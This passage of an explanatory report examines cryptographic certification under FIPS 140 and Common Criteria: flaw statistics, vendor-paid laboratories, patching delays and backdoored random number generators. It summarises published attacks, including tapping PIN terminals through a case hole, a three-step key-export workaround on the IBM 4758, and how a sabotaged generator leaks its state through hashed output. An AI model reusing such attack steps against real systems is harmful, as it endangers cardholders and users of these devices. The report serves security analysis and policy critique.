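The flaws in the 2002 modules involved physical security, random number generation or key management. Almost all the products also had documentation errors. The later percentages refer to flaws that vendors corrected during testing. NIST's 2011 handout *ITL’s Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* gives the same figures for modules as that year's report, and *ITL’s Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP)*, another NIST handout from 2011, does the same for algorithms.

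These are the best figures in favour of certification. Even by the lowest figure for modules, about a third had a security flaw that the vendor fixed before receiving a certificate. In the handout on modules, NIST concluded that without the programme the government would have had "less than a 50 percent chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography".

That conclusion goes too far because it assumes that vendors would have sold each module exactly as they submitted it to the laboratory, without finding any more flaws themselves. Some vendors may submit unfinished work because they expect the laboratory to check it. Others may be more careful because they know a test is coming, in which case the figures understate the benefit of testing. Applied to the 2013 figure, the conclusion's reasoning would have given the government a 65% chance.

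The percentages also don't separate dangerous flaws from minor breaches of the standard, so a predictable key and a missing self-test might each count as one flawed module. NIST collects the statistics every quarter and quotes the latest set, so the fall from 61% to 35% may reflect a different batch of products rather than better engineering. The lower rate for algorithms since 2002 could mean that vendors learned from the tests how to implement them correctly, or that more vendors reused code that had already passed.

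The laboratories' figures leave out any flaws the laboratories missed. A FortiOS module with a fixed X9.31 key and no other problem would have counted as free of flaws, because the standard didn't forbid such a key.

Common Criteria has no comparable figures, and Patel gives no frequencies for the errors that evaluators catch. A few corrections are publicly documented. For example, the revision history of one published security target reads "Expanded the TOE boundary to address certifier ORs", which means the vendor enlarged the target of evaluation in response to observation reports. Corrections like this make a certificate more accurate but don't necessarily make the product safer, because the vendor may have changed only the document.

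### The missing comparison with uncertified products

None of these studies compares the vulnerability rates of certified and uncertified products. Janovsky and colleagues compared only the types of flaw in certified products and open-source software. Kaluvuri and colleagues compared certified products only with each other. NIST's figures cover only modules that vendors chose to submit. Without a comparison group, there is no way to tell whether a rate of 7%, or even 53%, is good or bad for software of this kind.

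The YubiKey flaw that affected only the FIPS series comes close to such a comparison, but one product isn't enough to show how often certification introduces a flaw.

A proper study would match certified products with uncertified ones of the same type, age and popularity, from vendors that are equally open about their flaws. Researchers would also have to examine both groups with the same effort. Even then, vendors that seek certificates might have been more careful to begin with. Comparing certified and uncertified releases of the same product would reduce that problem. Researchers could also plant known flaws in a product, send it to several laboratories and count how many each one finds. This would measure how much the laboratories miss, which neither NIST's percentages nor the vulnerability databases can show.

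## Who pays for an evaluation, and who bears the cost when it fails?

The vendor pays for an evaluation and chooses the laboratory. When the laboratory misses a flaw, the loss usually falls on the buyer or on people who never bought the product. This arrangement can weaken the tests even if everyone is honest. A laboratory that asks more questions than its rivals takes longer and costs more, so vendors have a reason to go elsewhere.

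### The economics of certification

Anderson and Fuloria (2009), in *Certification and Evaluation*, explain the need for certificates with the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Of 100 cars for sale in a town, half are reliable and worth $2,000, half are "lemons" worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers might offer the average, $1,500, but hardly any owner of a good car wants to sell at that price, so the good cars leave the market and the price falls towards $1,000. Buyers of security products can't see the quality of the code either, so they have little reason to pay extra for it. A certificate should help them tell good products from bad ones.

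How strict a certifier is depends on whether it loses anything by being wrong. In the 19th century, after a series of boiler explosions, insurers helped devise some of the first certification procedures. Underwriters' Laboratories, founded in 1894, tested fire doors and extinguishers for the insurance industry. Insurers had to pay when a fire door failed, so lenient tests would have cost them money.

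According to *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012), the Ware Report of 1970 recommended that inspectors work for the head of the agency responsible for the system. Under the Orange Book, NSA engineers evaluated the products that would protect classified information. The NSA had good reason to want thorough evaluations, but vendors needed a government sponsor and often waited two or three years, so evaluated products lagged well behind the market. ITSEC let commercial laboratories do the lower-level evaluations at the vendor's expense, and the Common Criteria kept that model.

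The vendor now picks the laboratory and wants a quick pass. The buyer would prefer a thorough search for flaws but can't judge whether one took place. If someone else suffers the loss, the buyer also has little reason to ask whether the search was thorough. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when others bear the losses from their mistakes.

Governments can also have reasons not to challenge an evaluation. In the late 1990s, the British and German governments objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours, were insecure. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the French wrote a protection profile that suited their industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government then had to either accept the design or challenge a laboratory it had licensed itself, and it accepted the design.

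A certificate may even attract the worst sellers. In 2006 Ben Edelman studied websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe. According to Tyler Moore's lecture slides, *Economics*, 5.4% of those sites distributed spam or malicious software, compared with 2.5% of all sites. Buying the seal was presumably cheaper than cleaning up the site. The comparison is loose, because a Common Criteria evaluation costs far more and includes real tests. Patel's account also suggests that careful vendors pay less because their evaluations stall less often, but a vendor can save money just as well by making fewer security claims about its product.

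### The PIN entry devices

Shoppers in Britain pay by putting a bank card into a terminal and typing their PIN. For *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson bought two widely used models online, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, for under $20 each. British cards exchanged data with the terminal unencrypted. A single data line carried both the PIN and enough card details for criminals to make a magnetic strip copy and use it in cash machines abroad.

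The terminals protected the banks' secret keys fairly well, with sensors and hard resin around the main processor, but left the card's data line exposed. The Ingenico had a compartment at the back for optional expansion cards, and the circuit board behind it had 1 mm holes. A bent paper clip pushed through one of them reached the line, and the compartment hid the wire. On the Dione, the researchers drilled a 0.8 mm hole and pushed a needle into a connector. For BBC television, they repeated the Ingenico attack on a terminal from a London shop and captured a consenting journalist's PIN.

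Visa had approved both terminals. Its rules offered several ways to qualify, such as showing that defeating the tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal. The Ingenico had also passed an evaluation against a Common Criteria protection profile written by APACS, the British banks' trade association. That profile explicitly required terminals to resist devices that tap the PIN.

The researchers sent a draft of their paper to five organisations in November 2007 and later asked each of them questions. Their paper and their web page, *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, record the responses.

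| Organisation | Role | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ingenico | Maker of the i3300 | Acknowledged the draft but didn't answer the questions |
| VeriFone | Owner of the Dione brand | Said responsibility lay with APACS, Visa and GCHQ, and wouldn't name the evaluators |
| Visa | Approved both terminals | Downloaded the draft but never replied |
| APACS | Approved the i3300 | Denied that the evaluations were defective, called the attack harder than described, and kept the terminals in use |
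| GCHQ | Ran the British Common Criteria scheme | Said the i3300 had been "evaluated", not "certified", so GCHQ had no oversight of it |

Under GCHQ's distinction between "evaluated" and "certified" products, a laboratory licensed for Common Criteria work had examined the Ingenico terminal, but no national scheme had reviewed the result. APACS itself had approved the terminal on the basis of a secret report. GCHQ objected only if someone falsely called a product "certified", yet the official list of certified products was headed "List of evaluated products". The case is therefore better evidence of how a licensed laboratory may perform when no scheme checks its work than of what a full certification would have missed.

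APACS refused to name the laboratory or even the country that had licensed it, so the researchers had nowhere to complain. It also said it knew of no credible evaluation method that made reports public. GCHQ told the researchers that publication was a condition of certification, but this applies only to the short certification report.

Cardholders had the most to lose. Shops chose terminals from a list the banks had approved. When customers disputed a withdrawal, banks often accused them of lying or of being careless with their PIN. According to Murdoch and colleagues, banks asked courts to rely on certification as evidence but often withheld the reports customers needed to challenge it.

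Drimer and colleagues estimate that the banks saved perhaps $1 a card across 70 million accounts, or about $70 million, by issuing cheaper cards that couldn't encrypt the PIN. Counterfeit card fraud came to £72.3 million in the first half of 2007 alone. Encryption would have prevented only some of that fraud, but a bank that had to refund every victim would have seriously weighed the losses against the savings.

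Incentives may not explain the whole failure. The researchers also describe an attack, which they didn't build, that hides a thin circuit inside the card slot. They doubt that any cheap, compact terminal could prevent it. If they are right, no product could meet the requirement and the laboratory should have failed every one, which would be very hard for a laboratory that depends on vendors for its income.

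### Passing by choice of scope

A vendor doesn't need a lenient laboratory if the security target excludes the difficult attacks. The security target from Hikvision (2018), which covers 35 models of network camera at EAL2+, assumes that the cameras' network is completely isolated and that attackers "have no chance to connect any malicious devices" to it. It also leaves protection against internal attacks on the cameras' availability to the environment. If someone enters too many wrong passwords, the camera blocks that person's network address for 30 minutes, but restarting the camera lifts the block. Hikvision dismisses this weakness because an attacker would need physical access, "which is assumed not possible", although many security cameras hang in places that anyone can enter.

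Elsewhere, the same document justifies choosing EAL2 by describing an environment that "imposes no restrictions on assumed activity on applicable networks". This contradicts the document's own assumptions and would mislead a buyer who read only that passage.

*Hikvision Network Camera Series iDS-2CD7x V5.9.22 Security Target* (Zhu, 2026), which covers a newer series, claims EAL3+ and adds video encryption. It still requires the environment to stop attackers from intercepting and altering traffic on the local network. The revision history lists four rounds of corrections after comments from the Dutch scheme and two more after EUCC meetings, so the reviewers evidently read the document closely and left that condition in place.

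Module boundaries allow the same thing under FIPS 140. The IBM 4758, a device that guards banks' keys, was the first product to reach level 4. Its evaluation covered the hardware and core software, but not the program that decided which keys could leave the device. That program refused to export a 112-bit key under the protection of a 56-bit key, which an attacker could find by trying every possibility. Murdoch and colleagues describe a way around the rule:

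1. The attacker has the device make two 56-bit keys and finds both by brute force, which took two days in 2001.
2. The attacker joins them as the two halves of a 112-bit key, which the device accepts as strong.
3. The device exports its other keys under this key, and the attacker decrypts them.

According to Anderson and Fuloria, most of IBM's customers didn't know that the certificate left out the program.

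Microsoft spent three years and millions of dollars on the EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002). The unrealistic assumptions in this evaluation came from the protection profile, which derived from an Orange Book class dated 1985. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro quotes the profile's assumption of a "non-hostile and well-managed user community", which he translates as advice not to connect the computer to the internet, run email or install software from anyone you don't fully trust. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) points out that the profile did allow networks, but only if the entire network operated under the same constraints and the same management.

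Shapiro concluded that Microsoft had paid to prove that Windows met an inadequate set of requirements. He also claimed, wrongly, that EAL4 evaluators need not look at the software at all. In *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jarvis (2004) quoted the methodology, which requires them to examine a sample of the code. But more careful examination would not have strengthened the requirements. Shapiro thought Microsoft had chosen the most complete operating-system profile available, but Jarvis disagreed and mentioned a stricter one that Windows couldn't have met.

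### Do the official safeguards work?

Governments knew about the conflict of interest when they handed evaluation to commercial laboratories. They license the laboratories, review their reports and can withdraw a licence. GCHQ told Drimer and colleagues that its direct involvement in each certification counters any race to the bottom.

The threat to withdraw a laboratory's licence doesn't seem very credible. Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost one by 2012, although laboratories with high standards complained of losing business. Schemes may use milder sanctions that outsiders never hear about. But withdrawing a licence would cast doubt on every certificate that relied on the laboratory's work, and might send evaluation work abroad. TÜViT, the German laboratory that had missed the EUCLEAK flaw, evaluated Infineon's patched firmware in 2024. The flaw was hard to find,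 so the laboratory's continued work doesn't prove that supervision was lax.

Accreditation is meant to ensure that laboratories are competent. But when laboratories passed products with hard-coded keys, NIST partly blamed staff skills and workload, as well as conflicts of interest. These causes are probably connected. If vendors choose laboratories on price and speed, the laboratories have less money for experienced staff and less time for each product.

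Scheme reviewers can easily spot when a prescribed test is missing, but they are much less likely to notice an attack that nobody thought of. Patel explains that no rule can specify how to find an unknown flaw, so the depth of the search depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. Commercial pressure can therefore lead evaluators to search less without breaking any rule.

Exact conformance is a better safeguard against a narrow scope. In one of Patel's examples, a profile requires a device to store its own audit records, but the device has nowhere to put them. The vendor has to change the product or give up its claim of conformance. Hikvision's 2018 security target followed no profile, so a scheme that required a good one could have prevented the target's convenient assumptions.

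Exact conformance, however, helps only if the profile is sound and the laboratory tests against it properly. Problems still arose with Windows, which followed a profile, and with the Ingenico terminal, which passed against one that demanded the right protection. Drimer and colleagues describe a 1999 profile for cash machines, written by a group of manufacturers and computer companies, which states that it "has elected not to include any security policy". NIAP reduces the risk of an unsound profile by accepting only those it has approved.

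### Agencies that also gather intelligence

The NSA runs the American scheme, and GCHQ ran the British one when the researchers tested the terminals. Both agencies want their own governments to use secure products, but they also intercept foreign communications, so they benefit when foreign targets use weak ones. Vendors sell much the same products to both groups, and other countries recognise the certificates.

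The NSA's part in Dual_EC makes this more than a theoretical worry. That episode concerned a standard, though, and the published evidence does not show that NIAP certified a product it knew to be flawed. An agency could also benefit without interfering in an evaluation, because laboratories list residual vulnerabilities in their confidential reports, and an agency with large resources may be able to exploit some of them.

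Other countries separate the two jobs, at least formally. Sweden's scheme is part of its defence procurement agency, and Germany's belongs to a federal office for information security.

### Who else could pay, or choose the laboratory?

A buyer who paid the laboratory would want a thorough search. Anderson and Fuloria argue that buyers of industrial control systems should drive certification and have more than one certifier to choose from, though they don't go as far as proposing that buyers pay. The owners of power stations and refineries suffer the losses from sabotage, know their equipment and are powerful enough to make demands. The oil company Shell had already agreed to push for one private certification in its purchasing. Large buyers can also punish a vendor directly. Shell withdrew card terminals from its British petrol stations in 2006 after a fraud, and the vendor sold its terminal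 business. Cardholders and small shops have no such power, and any single buyer who pays for a good evaluation is paying for something that benefits everyone else too.

If the state paid for evaluations, laboratories would no longer need to please vendors, but the long delays seen under the Orange Book could return. If the state's evaluators worked for an intelligence agency, that agency would also gain more control over the results.

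Vendors could keep paying for evaluations while the scheme assigned laboratories at random. A laboratory could then fail a product without losing the vendor's next contract. The United States has only nine approved laboratories, and some products need rare expertise, so the choice would often be limited. A new laboratory would also have to learn a product that the previous one already knew. Vendors could still shop around between countries unless several schemes adopted the rule together.

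Publishing more about evaluations is probably the cheapest improvement. Researchers found the hard-coded X9.31 keys by reading public security policies, though the policies had been available for years before anyone did. Detailed laboratory reports would reveal more, including trade secrets and working attacks, so schemes would have to remove some passages or delay publication. The case for publishing is strongest when people, such as cardholders, have to rely on a product they didn't choose.

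Drimer and colleagues propose that the certification body pay outsiders $10,000 for each vulnerability they find in a product certified at EAL3, and $100,000 at EAL4, if the public has no choice but to rely on the product. Careless laboratories would then cost the certification body, which regulates them, money. The body could in turn require a deposit from vendors.

In the sec-certs data, 3,114 vulnerabilities were linked to 362 certificates. A $10,000 reward for each vulnerability would have cost about $31 million, or $86,000 per affected certificate, which is less than a typical evaluation costs. This estimate is rough, because many of those flaws were outside the evaluated parts and wouldn't qualify, but the rewards would also encourage people to find more.

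Anderson and Fuloria think certification most often fails because of bad incentives, such as when no powerful party is liable. It also matters greatly which party is liable. European law made the owners of certified signature devices liable, without limit, for any signature that appeared to come from their device, even if they hadn't made it. By 2009, almost nobody had bought such a device.

For card terminals, the obvious party to bear the cost of a failed evaluation is the bank, which approves the equipment and decides whether cards encrypt the PIN. US rules already gave bank customers better protection against such losses than most Europeans had. Laboratories are harder to hold liable, because one bad evaluation could cause losses far beyond their income. They would probably need insurance, which would give insurers a financial reason to check the quality of their work.

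## What happens to a certificate when the product changes or a flaw is found?

A certificate covers only the version that the laboratory examined. When the vendor fixes a flaw, the fixed version is initially uncertified, while the flawed version often stays certified for a time. Both systems have procedures for extending a certificate to a new version, but vendors can release a patch much faster than a laboratory and a government body can approve it.

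### The operator's choice

Suppose a US agency runs a firewall whose encryption module, version 4.1, has a FIPS 140 validation. A researcher publishes a flaw in the module, and a week later the vendor releases version 4.2.

| Event | Version 4.1 | Version 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The CMVP validates the module | Validated, no known flaw | Doesn't exist yet |
| A researcher publishes the flaw | Validated, known flaw | Doesn't exist yet |
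| The vendor releases the patch | Validated, known flaw | Fixed, not validated |
| The laboratory tests the patch and reports to the CMVP | Validated, known flaw | Fixed, not validated |
| The CMVP accepts the update | May lose its validation | Fixed and validated |

Between the events in the second and last rows, the agency can't run a version that is both validated and free of the flaw. Common Criteria products have the same problem. Patel describes fleets of certified devices in which some have been patched and no longer run the certified version, while others still run it and remain exposed.

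NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated in August 2026) recommends that agencies patch known risks quickly and get the new version validated afterwards. This is sound security advice, but NIST's rules treat unvalidated encryption as no encryption. An agency that follows the advice has therefore formally stopped protecting its data, and it may have trouble with an auditor who checks only certificate numbers. NIST leaves the decision to each agency because the CMVP has neither the information nor the authority to make it.

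Many operators don't get to choose. Hurst (2026) points out in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that a manufacturer may have built its own copy of OpenSSL into a program. Updating the host computer's copy then doesn't update the program's, and one program can contain several copies that do different jobs. The operator has to wait for the manufacturer, who may be waiting for whoever maintains the module.

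An administrator can also take a device out of its certified configuration without installing anything. Patel's examples are enabling a cipher suite for one old client and forgetting to switch back a troubleshooting setting. The device gives no warning, and nobody has the job of watching for such changes. Patel suggests adding a command that reports whether the device is still in its evaluated configuration. Online services that change every few days are harder to deal with, because they may have no stable version to certify.

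### How a patched module regains its validation

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024) defines twelve kinds of submission, from rebranding a module to validating a new one. The kind determines how long the vendor waits in the queue. The table shows the main routes for a changed module and is based largely on a later edition, NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025).

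| Change to the module | Queue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant to security | Separate, for shorter reviews | Updated certificate |
| Fix for a published vulnerability | Separate, for shorter reviews | Updated certificate, which may no longer cover the flawed version |
| Replacement of a retired algorithm | Separate, for shorter reviews | New certificate |
| Less than 30% of the security-relevant parts | Same as for new modules | New certificate |
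| More than 30% | Same as for new modules | New certificate after a full validation |

FIPS 140-2 had a similar route for security fixes. According to atsec's *Zen or the art of FIPS certificate maintenance*, NIST waived its fee for them to encourage vendors to patch. The laboratory repeated only the relevant tests, and the certificate kept its original expiry date. Thales' *Reconciling vulnerability responses within FIPS 140 security certifications* (2018) notes that FIPS 140 historically did not require vendors to have a process for managing vulnerabilities. Common Criteria has optional requirements for such a process.

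Outsiders can't easily measure how long the route for security fixes takes. NIST publishes a list of modules under review, but it includes only submissions that lead to a new certificate. Security fixes aren't listed because they update an existing certificate.

The ordinary route can take most of a year. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel network module shows 341 days on the list, from June 2025 to May 2026, including 250 days waiting for a reviewer. Another sec-certs entry gives at least 1,226 days for Oracle's Acme Packet VME, but that figure probably combines two submissions. The module first appeared under FIPS 140-2 and went from the final stage back to the start of the queue in November 2025.

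AI tools now find flaws faster, so vendors have more patches to submit and operators face this choice more often. NIST's main response to the growing workload is still the automated review system it is developing, which won't shorten the time a laboratory needs to retest a module.

### Common Criteria maintenance

When a vendor changes a product certified under Common Criteria, it describes the changes in an impact analysis report and sends it to the scheme. If the scheme agrees that the changes are minor, it issues a maintenance update without repeating the whole evaluation. Major changes need a re-evaluation, in which the laboratory can reuse earlier results. A re-evaluation can be fairly quick when the vendor is in a hurry. For example, BSI certified patched firmware for Infineon's TPMs about three months after Infineon had a working fix for EUCLEAK.

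Janovsky and colleagues looked for certificates where a vulnerability became public after certification and a maintenance update followed. They found 25 such updates and read the documents for each. All contained some analysis of vulnerabilities, but three patterns troubled the researchers:

- One vendor left a vulnerable feature in the product. It changed the manual to ensure that the feature, "which is disabled by default, remains disabled".
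- Another used an update to fix three vulnerabilities three years after certification. All three had been public before the product was first certified.
- Several vendors argued that a vulnerability was outside the target of evaluation. They gave their reasons in the impact analysis report, which the schemes don't publish.

Switching off a vulnerable feature can be a reasonable defence if customers follow the manual. The three-year delay is harder to excuse, because the evaluators should have found flaws that were already public. The claims about scope may all be correct, but a buyer cannot check them and may use the feature that the vendor left out of the evaluation.

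There were few updates, even though the study linked 362 certificates to known vulnerabilities. Many of those vulnerabilities became public before certification or after the certificate had expired. Vendors may have fixed the rest in ordinary releases without asking for certificate maintenance, in which case customers who patched were running uncertified versions.

The EUCC, set out in Regulation 2024/482, makes vendors' duties more explicit. A vendor that learns of a possible vulnerability must record it and analyse its impact, including, where relevant, the attack potential needed to exploit it. If the flaw probably affects the product's conformity, the vendor must report it to the certification body without undue delay. The vendor then proposes a remedy, and the certification body reviews the certificate, with new laboratory work if the change requires it. The certification body must withdraw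 the certificate if the flaw has no remedy, unless exploiting it takes more attack potential than the certificate covers. It can suspend the certificate if the vendor doesn't propose a remedy in time.

The regulation also requires the maker of a certified component to warn companies whose own certificates depend on it. With such a rule, the maker of Estonia's identity cards might have learned of ROCA sooner. The EUCC has applied only since February 2025, so there has been little time to test these procedures in practice.

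### When a certificate ends, and whether buyers learn why

A FIPS 140 validation can be active, historical or revoked. The 2025 manual and NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* set out the sharply different consequences of each status for federal agencies.

| Status | Usual reason | What agencies can do |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The validation is within its term, normally five years | Use the module in new and existing systems |
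| Historical | The term has ended, an algorithm has lost its approval, or the module contains another one that is now historical | Keep using it in existing systems, after assessing the risk |
| Revoked | The module has a security flaw, the vendor gave false information, or the documents contain errors that affect security | Stop using it |

When someone reports a flaw in a validated module, NIST and its Canadian partner investigate with the testing laboratory. The two government bodies can revoke the validation, add a warning to the module's public entry or do nothing. The laboratory therefore helps investigate a flaw it may have missed, although the government bodies can report the laboratory to the organisation that accredits it.

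NIST may keep a module on the active list after learning of a flaw in it, while the vendor prepares a correction. It considers how serious the flaw is, how soon the fix will come and whether the vendor reported the flaw itself. The last factor gives vendors a reason to disclose flaws.

A module usually becomes historical for reasons unrelated to any flaw in the product. ScreenOS, for example, lost its active status over a retired algorithm. NIST's transition tables set dates on which whole groups of modules become historical, such as 1 July 2022 for those with certain older methods of agreeing on keys. Modules that used the old cipher Triple-DES for encryption became historical on 1 January 2024 if they were validated under FIPS 140-3, but the change did not affect modules validated under FIPS 140-2.

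Buyers can see a module's status but often not the reason for a change. NIST's entry for the Go Cryptographic Module, a library for programs written in the Go language, shows that it is active until 12 November 2031 and warns that the validation gives no assurance about keys loaded from outside. Each module's entry also lists the date of every later update and the laboratory responsible. According to the manual, readers should contact the laboratory to find out what changed.

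Common Criteria certificates normally last five years and then go to an archive. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 that had been valid for less than a year, which a vendor is unlikely to have planned. Only two had a known vulnerability, so the researchers suspect that most ended early for other reasons. The public records don't show whether anyone withdrew these certificates, or why.

### The end of FIPS 140-2

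*FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reported on 21 September 2026 that the remaining active FIPS 140-2 validations had become historical that day. The transition plan set the date, regardless of whether a module had a flaw. Agencies could keep the modules in existing systems but needed FIPS 140-3 modules for new ones. NIST had warned years earlier that buyers might have a limited choice at first.

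Many replacements were still waiting for validation. FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, counted the waiting modules in July. NIST's lists are four months more recent, with modules under review listed as of 30 November and modules in laboratory testing (the *IUT List*) as of 28 November.

| Stage | July 2026 | End of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under review by the CMVP | 285 | 181 |
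| In laboratory testing | 234 | 226 |
| Total | 519 | 407 |

The CMVP's queue had shrunk by more than a third. Of the 172 modules on the November list, about 50 were waiting for the laboratory to resolve the CMVP's comments, and only 13 were waiting for a review to start. Nine of those 13 had been waiting for less than five weeks. The other four, storage drives from SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025, but a review can't start until the laboratory pays NIST's fee, so the CMVP may not have caused the delay. A new submission now seems unlikely to wait 250 days for a reviewer, as Intel's module did.

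The laboratory stage had barely changed. Microsoft's modules for Windows 11 version 24H2 and Windows Server 2025 had been on the list of modules in laboratory testing since April 2025. Apple's modules for version 26 of its operating systems were still under CMVP review when the modules for version 27 entered laboratory testing in October 2026. Vendors choose whether to appear on the laboratory and CMVP review lists, so both may be incomplete. A vendor can also add a module to the laboratory list long before its test report is finished.

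Part of the CMVP's progress came from checking less before it issued a certificate. In June 2024 it began offering interim validations, which last two years instead of five, for modules submitted before 2024. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* describes the approach to laboratories' work as "Trust but verify". This approach relies more heavily on laboratories that have missed serious flaws before. Vendors can still submit security fixes for an interim certificate. NIST says the interim option greatly sped up processing, but the earliest interim validations would have started to expire in mid-2026, so their vendors had to renew them during the same busy period.

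FedRAMP gives cloud providers three options if their planned module isn't ready:

1. They can switch to a different module that already has a FIPS 140-3 validation.
2. They can stay on the historical module and record this as an open vulnerability.
3. They can move early to the new version, before its validation, and record that as an open vulnerability instead.

FedRAMP leaves the choice to the provider. The second and third options put a missing certificate in the same register as actual vulnerabilities, even if neither version has a known flaw. This is more practical than treating the new module's output as unencrypted, and it lets a provider install a better version before it is certified.

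The delay also affects protection against quantum computers. Large ones could break the public-key methods in common use, so NIST has standardised replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. OpenSSL released both in April 2025, but its module wasn't validated until November 2026. In December, Hurst found that 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered either algorithm. Vendors that use OpenSSL's validated module can put their own name on the certificate, but they still have to build the module into their products and test it there. Until they do, customers who must use validated cryptography can't switch to the new algorithms, even though browsers already use post-quantum key agreement.

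## Could testing have found a deliberately hidden flaw?

No amount of testing Dual_EC's output could have shown whether anyone held a trapdoor to it. People who can inspect a generator's design, code and history have a much better chance of finding a hidden flaw. A fairly cheap inspection would have found most of the flaws described so far, but the rules seldom required one.

### Why more output tests don't help

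The idea of an undetectable trapdoor is older than Dual_EC. In *Kleptography*, Young and Yung (1997) studied a manufacturer that builds its own public key into a sealed cryptographic device, which then leaks its user's secrets through numbers that look normal. In one scheme, the device performs two Diffie–Hellman exchanges and computes the second secret number from the first in a way that only the manufacturer can repeat. Someone who takes the device apart will find the public key and realise there is a trapdoor, but can't use it.

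*A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators*, by Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues, defines exactly what makes a generator secure. A tester receives a batch of numbers and must decide whether they came from the generator or from a truly random source. Suppose a test answers "generator" for 51% of the generator's batches and for 50% of the random ones. Its advantage is the difference, 0.01. A generator is secure if no test that runs in a feasible time has more than a negligible advantage. A backdoored generator meets this condition for everyone except the holder of a secret key, who can recover its state.

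The definition already covers repeated testing. A laboratory that runs a thousand different tests on a million outputs has in effect run one large test, and the limit applies to that combined test.

Such generators exist if, and only if, there is public-key encryption whose encrypted messages look like random bits. Dodis and colleagues proved this in both directions:

- Given the encryption, a saboteur can build the generator. At each step it creates a new secret, keeps it as the next state, and outputs an encrypted copy that only the saboteur can open.
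- Given the generator, anyone can send the saboteur a secret bit. The sender transmits the generator's output for a 1 and truly random numbers for a 0, and only the saboteur can tell which is which.

A test that could always recognise the output of a backdoored generator would therefore break this kind of public-key encryption, which cryptographers can already build from elliptic curves. Nobody knows how to build public-key encryption from block ciphers and hash functions alone. Degabriele, Paterson and colleagues (2016) point out in *Backdoors in Pseudorandom Number Generators* that a generator made only from those parts is therefore less likely to contain such a trapdoor. Such a generator can still have a weakness like the fixed X9.31 key.

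Dual_EC was a clumsy example because its output is slightly biased. The best published test distinguishes it from random output with an advantage of about 0.01 after roughly 65,000 steps of work. But the bias is there whether or not anyone knows d, the secret number relating the generator's two points, and Dodis and colleagues describe a similar generator without the bias. Inspecting the constants would not help either. Ball, Dodis and Goldin explain in *Immunizing Backdoored PRGs* that a point computed from a secret d follows exactly the same probability distribution as one picked honestly at random. A tester with unlimited computing power could find d, but this would not show that anyone had known it, because some d exists for any pair of points.

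In ScreenOS, for example, the releases with the intruder's Q produced output that nobody could distinguish from that of earlier releases, according to Checkoway and colleagues. They contrast this with an accidental fault in the Debian operating system that researchers detected from outside. From 2006 to 2008, Debian's version of OpenSSL could produce only about 32,000 different keys of each type and size, so separate computers ended up with the same keys.

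### Hashing the output or adding entropy

Users of a validated module usually can't replace its generator, but they may be able to process its output. They could apply a hash function, which turns any input into a short scrambled digest, so that an attacker never sees the raw numbers. This would have stopped the known attack on Dual_EC. Checkoway and colleagues suggest hashing a generator's output before using it as a nonce, or using separate generators for nonces and keys.

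Hashing a generator's output doesn't protect against a saboteur who knows in advance which hash function the user will apply. The generator can encrypt its state with the saboteur's public key and leak the encrypted copy one bit at a time. If the next bit is a 1, the generator tries candidate outputs until it finds one whose hash starts with 1. This takes two attempts on average, so a 512-bit copy takes 512 outputs and about 1,024 attempts. The encrypted bits look random, so the hashes do too. Any other fixed processing fails in the same way, including dropping most of the bits.

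The user can defeat this trick by adding a random value, called a salt, to the hash's input. The salt may become public later, but the saboteur must not know it while designing the generator. Dodis and colleagues proved that this works if the hash function behaves like an ideal random function.

Ball and colleagues looked for a method that needs no salt, and considered running two copies of the generator from independent starting states. Combining the two outputs bit by bit is not safe, because a saboteur could use a form of encryption that still works after the outputs are combined. Hashing the two outputs together is safe, again if the hash function is ideal. They also showed that the usual kinds of proof are unlikely to establish this from more ordinary assumptions, so the method has weaker theoretical support than most of cryptography.

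A sabotaged generator can leak its earlier outputs even if it accepts fresh entropy. Fresh entropy should stop a saboteur from following the generator's state, because nobody can predict the new input. But Degabriele and colleagues designed a generator that stores snapshots of its recent states and sometimes outputs an encrypted snapshot instead of an ordinary number. The saboteur can decrypt it and recover outputs the generator produced several refreshes earlier.

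The snapshots take up room, and the same paper proves that the number of earlier states a saboteur can recover in full depends on the size of the generator's state. If a generator has a much larger state than it needs, a reviewer should ask why. The proof doesn't cover future states, so it doesn't show how far ahead a saboteur could predict them as the generator takes in fresh entropy.

### What reviewers can find by looking inside

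A trapdoor like Dual_EC's depends on a constant of unknown origin, so reviewers can ask how the constant was generated. The NSA provided a good explanation for the hash function SHA-256, whose 64 main constants come from the cube roots of the first 64 prime numbers. The cube root of 2 begins 1.2599210498, and multiplying the part after the decimal point by 2^32 and rounding down gives the first constant, 1,116,352,408. Anyone can repeat the calculation. A designer could still secretly try thousands of plausible methods until one produced a weak constant, but requiring a simple method leaves less room for this.

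A security proof doesn't remove the need to know how a design's constants were chosen. Ball and colleagues note that the output of a simplified Dual_EC provably looks random to the public even if the designer kept d, the secret number that lets its holder predict that output.

To catch an error like the one in ScreenOS, reviewers need to know where the output came from. Checkoway and colleagues propose tracing every buffer of random numbers back to an appropriate function, such as a block cipher or a hash. They did this by hand with the decompiled code. Software can do similar tracing automatically. In 2010, Adam Langley of Google released a tool that marks secret data in memory and reports whenever a program's execution path or memory accesses depend on it. A tool like this would flag the AES table lookups that leaked keys from CTR_DRBG.

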